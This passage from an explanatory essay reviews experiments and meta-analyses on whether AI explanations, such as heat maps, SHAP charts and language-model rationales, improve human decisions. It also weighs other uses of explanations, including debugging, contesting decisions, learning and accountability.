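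The rates of 48% and 34% pool all four conditions, including the one without explanations, so they can't be used to measure the value of an explanation. That would require the same two rates for the prediction-only group, which Spillner and colleagues show in a chart without printing the numbers. By the formula, an explanation that makes people switch 10 percentage points more often when this system is wrong must also make them switch about 7 points more often when it is right to break even. If the system were less accurate than the person, the increase in switching when it is right would have to be larger than the increase when it is wrong.

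### Pooling the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each effect as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$, 95% interval -0.39 to -0.07), so complementary performance was the exception.

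Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations and more to which tasks people and AI do best. That goes further than their evidence, because the experiments with and without explanations also differed in many other ways, and they put a route through a maze in the same category as a bar chart of feature scores. The average effect could be near zero because some explanations help and others do harm. They acknowledge that they had too few studies to test such combinations.

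Whether people or the AI were more accurate alone predicted the combination's performance much more strongly. Where people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both ($g = 0.46$), and where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). One study that Vaccaro and colleagues cite used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People judged 55% of hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the 73% they would have reached by always following it. With bird pictures, they went from 81% alone to 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

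Two other meta-analyses address the value of explanations more directly. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) compared people working alone, with AI predictions, and with both predictions and explanations. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that their analysis covered 44 studies from nine papers, and that people given both did better than people alone, but not significantly better than people given only predictions. Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, likewise found that explained predictions improved people's performance in classification tasks, but that the explanations were not the main reason. The type of explanation hardly mattered. The effect of explanations varied with the studies' risk of bias, so the quality of an experiment may influence whether explanations appear to work.

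Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful reading of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected. They note that the typical study had no practice trials and never told participants the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When people working with an AI had both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone ($g = 0.30$, 95% interval -0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two ($g = -0.31$, -0.48 to -0.11). Perhaps people need to see which explanations went with mistakes before they can use explanations.

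The result with feedback rests on only 24 of the 370 differences, and no study varied feedback experimentally. It also isn't a comparison with the prediction-only condition. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, which gave feedback, people did about as well without explanations as with them. The official may wait years for an outcome and so would have little feedback to learn from.

The largest collection so far is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. It covers only generative AI, with 1,955 differences from 420 papers. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the figures. The overall pattern is the same as in 2024. People did better with AI than alone ($g = 0.53$), but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone ($g = -0.35$).

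This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone ($p = 0.002$). Those gains include whatever the prediction contributed, and the experiments with explanations may also have used stronger AI or tasks on which performance was easier to improve. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. They also checked only small samples of the agents' work. The finding is a reason to run more experiments with a prediction-only condition, but it doesn't overturn the earlier results.

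### Heat maps, dogs and everyday objects

The value of an explanation can vary with the task, and an average across tasks can hide this. In a 2021 study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed 320 lay participants pictures with a label chosen by a classifier and its confidence, and asked them whether each label was right. Some saw nothing else. Others also saw either a heat map of the areas that mattered for the label, made with one of two standard methods (GradCAM or extremal perturbation), or three similar pictures from the chosen category. A further group saw a heat map from a program that marks the most noticeable object in a picture without using the classifier.

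The table shows how often each group was right about pictures from ImageNet, a large collection that includes many everyday objects, and about pictures of dogs from 120 breeds.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
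| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, seeing similar pictures improved people's decisions by 3.6 percentage points, while the GradCAM heat map made almost no difference. On pictures of dogs, similar pictures and one kind of heat map made people's decisions significantly worse. Most people know what a kettle looks like, so three pictures of kettles help them see that a label is wrong. But if someone can't tell a Bernese mountain dog from a Gordon setter, three pictures of Bernese mountain dogs may just convince them that a wrong label is right.

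The experiment put explanations that encourage people to agree at an unusual disadvantage. A third of the pictures in the pool had ordinary wrong labels, and the researchers had altered another third almost invisibly to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on dogs.

The researchers also estimated how people would have done with unaltered pictures in their natural proportions. In this estimate, showing similar pictures worked best for dogs, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for automatically accepting or rejecting labels based on the classifier's confidence. The same explanation can therefore help or hurt decisions, depending on how often the classifier is right.

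In natural proportions, heat maps also helped on ImageNet. People reached 84.8% with the label and confidence, and up to 88.8% with a heat map as well. But people who saw the heat map made without the classifier also gained, though they learned nothing about the classifier's reasons. They may have become more sceptical, since they rejected labels more often than the other groups, or the map may have drawn their attention to the right object.

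Later work mostly supports these doubts about heat maps. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of such studies, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while features of the explanations had surprisingly little impact. It also found that the effects depended heavily on which conditions researchers compared.

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report a clear exception in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They compared experts who were given heat maps with experts who saw only the AI's output, using tasks from the experts' own work. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with heat maps, though this can be a small drop in percentage points if errors are rare. Comparing against the AI's output alone is the right test, and the result favours explanations. Experts who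 know what a fault looks like may be able to check the marked area directly, as people could check a route through a maze.

### The same support in different tasks

Cohen and colleagues followed their first study with two larger ones, in which each participant saw only one kind of support. The participants were science and engineering students, 20 per group, who earned money for right answers. The AI was right on six of the ten problems in every condition.

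In the first of these studies, 100 students solved hard visual puzzles like the earlier ones. Those without AI were right 24.6% of the time, while the four groups with AI were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. No kind of support was significantly better than the prediction alone. Written explanations from a language model may have made mistakes harder to notice. When the AI was wrong, people who read the explanations found the right answer in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability the AI gave to each option. This difference just missed statistical significance, and the two groups had received predictions from different models.

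In the second study, 80 students answered LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, and the result was quite different.

| Shown with the prediction | Followed the AI when right | Found the answer when the AI was wrong | All answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
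| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations had a value of 24 points, and they helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. People who read them did better than the AI's 60%. Persuasiveness alone could not produce this pattern, because more persuasive text would also have made people accept more wrong answers.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a verbal problem but is hard to translate into shapes. An explanation may also give readers an argument to check against the question, and a flaw in that argument can point them to another option. The probabilities were less useful here because the model often assigned its wrong answers a probability close to 100%.

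A second possibility is that the group with the model's explanations happened to include better test-takers, who would also have accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. The study had no group without AI and didn't record people's answers before they saw the model's, so it can't show how well each group would have done alone. Chance probably doesn't explain all of the 24-point gap, but it could explain part of it. In Fernandes and colleagues' much larger LSAT experiment, summaries of GPT-5's reasoning made almost no difference to scores. That experiment used different problems and a different kind of text, but Cohen's study should still be repeated with more people before anyone relies on so large an effect.

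### What an ideal reader could gain

If an explanation has no measurable value, it may have contained nothing useful, or people may have failed to use what it contained. Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and colleagues use decision theory to tell these apart. They compare people with an ideal reader who has the same information, knows how often each combination of information goes with each outcome, and always chooses the action with the best expected result. If $I$ is the information, $y$ the outcome and $u(a,y)$ the payoff of action $a$, the ideal reader earns on average

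$$R(I) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,y)\mid I\bigr]\Bigr]$$

An explanation could add at most the difference between $R$ with the explanation and $R$ without it. Unlike accuracy, payoffs can also reflect that overlooking a student in trouble is worse than wasting a tutoring place.

For student 2309's SHAP chart, this difference is zero if the ideal reader already has his full record, because the chart contains no further information about him. A real official can't use the record as well as the ideal reader, so the chart may still help her by drawing her attention to the grades. In that case it helps by making information easier to use, and designers should test whether it does that better than alternatives such as moving the grades to the top of the record.

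Guo and colleagues' 2024 framework also separates two ways people fall short of the ideal. They may follow the system too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it in the wrong cases. The drop-out figures can be split in a similar way. With the switch rates of 48% and 34%, people switch in about 42% of disagreements. Switching equally often but at random would give 68.8% accuracy. Participants reached 71.7%, so their ability to tell good advice from bad added about 3 percentage points, but they would have reached 73.3% by always following the system.

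Picking the right side in every disagreement would give 90.8%, but even an ideal reader could not reach that, because two students with identical records can have different outcomes. Measuring people against perfect hindsight unfairly blames them for mistakes nobody could have avoided.

In a related criticism from 2025, Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue, according to Berger and colleagues, that many experiments don't give even an ideal decision-maker enough information to identify the correct response. For example, an official who doesn't know the classifier's accuracy can't work out that always following it would beat her own judgment. The criticism weakens claims that people are irrational when they reject advice. It doesn't change the measured difference between people with and without an explanation, though that difference may not hold for people who know more about the system.

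### Finding faults and contesting decisions

An explanation that doesn't improve the decision at hand may still be useful in other ways. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the field should stop trying to win users' trust by explaining opaque models after the fact, and should test and certify the models' output instead. But they accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

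Debugging Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier by removing its accidental features led to about 1,170 more correct predictions per 10,000 web pages, including many for which nobody would ever read an explanation. An experiment that measures single decisions would miss this gain. To measure it, researchers could give two groups of testers the same predictions, show explanations to only one group, and compare how many faults each finds.

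The evidence is less favourable when the fault is not so obvious. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that people who debug models rely heavily on the predicted labels and much less on heat maps. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists can also come to trust a faulty model too much after seeing explanations. Finding faults is still the best supported of these other uses, at least for faults that a tester would recognise on sight.

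Explanations could also help the people a decision affects. Afroogh and colleagues say that the European Union's 2016 data protection law established a "right to explanation", and they list contesting wrong decisions among the aims of explaining AI. Suppose the student whose grades from abroad arrived late receives her own chart. She can see that the missing grades counted against her and send them in. She is better placed than the official to notice such a mistake because she knows her own circumstances.

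Experiments in which officials or doctors accept or reject a prediction give little evidence about this use, and Afroogh and colleagues' position paper doesn't test it. A suitable test would compare how many wrong decisions, and how many right ones, people get reversed with and without an explanation. Faithfulness matters more here than for a reader who can check the answer directly. If ChatGPT adds a reason that never influenced the classifier, the student may contest that reason in her appeal. Even a faithful SHAP chart doesn't show her which change would have led to a different prediction.

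### Learning the task and assigning responsibility

To find out whether explanations teach people anything, researchers have to take the AI away afterwards. When Bauer and colleagues did this in their lending game, investors who had seen explanations kept using some of the classifier's reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also mention work in which heat maps helped teach people to tell butterflies apart. Explanations can therefore have lasting effects that the accuracy of assisted decisions doesn't measure.

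These effects are beneficial only if people learn something true. The investors had no feedback, so they could learn the classifier's mistakes as well as what it got right. A biologist's correct labels can fix a learner's mistakes about butterflies, but an official whose classifier gives age too much weight may learn to do the same. Generative AI without safeguards can also harm learning, according to a 2025 study of high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, cited in the 2026 paper by Vaccaro and colleagues. A fair test of explanations would compare people's unaided accuracy before and after using the AI, include a group that sees only its predictions, and give everyone the true answers as feedback.

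An explanation can also help establish who was at fault after a bad decision. If the university stores each chart, an investigator can later see that the classifier relied on missing grades and that the official was shown this. The investigator could then ask why the grades were missing and why the official didn't check. Afroogh and colleagues note that some projects aim to satisfy regulators who want such accountability. A stored explanation is useful as evidence only if it is faithful, which rules out the text that GPT-4V wrote in the skin study to justify a diagnosis it had been given.

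The same chart may make the official feel less responsible when she decides, as Matschak and colleagues' results on car prices tentatively suggest. But if charts have no value to officials at the moment of decision, a university could keep them for its investigators without showing them to officials.
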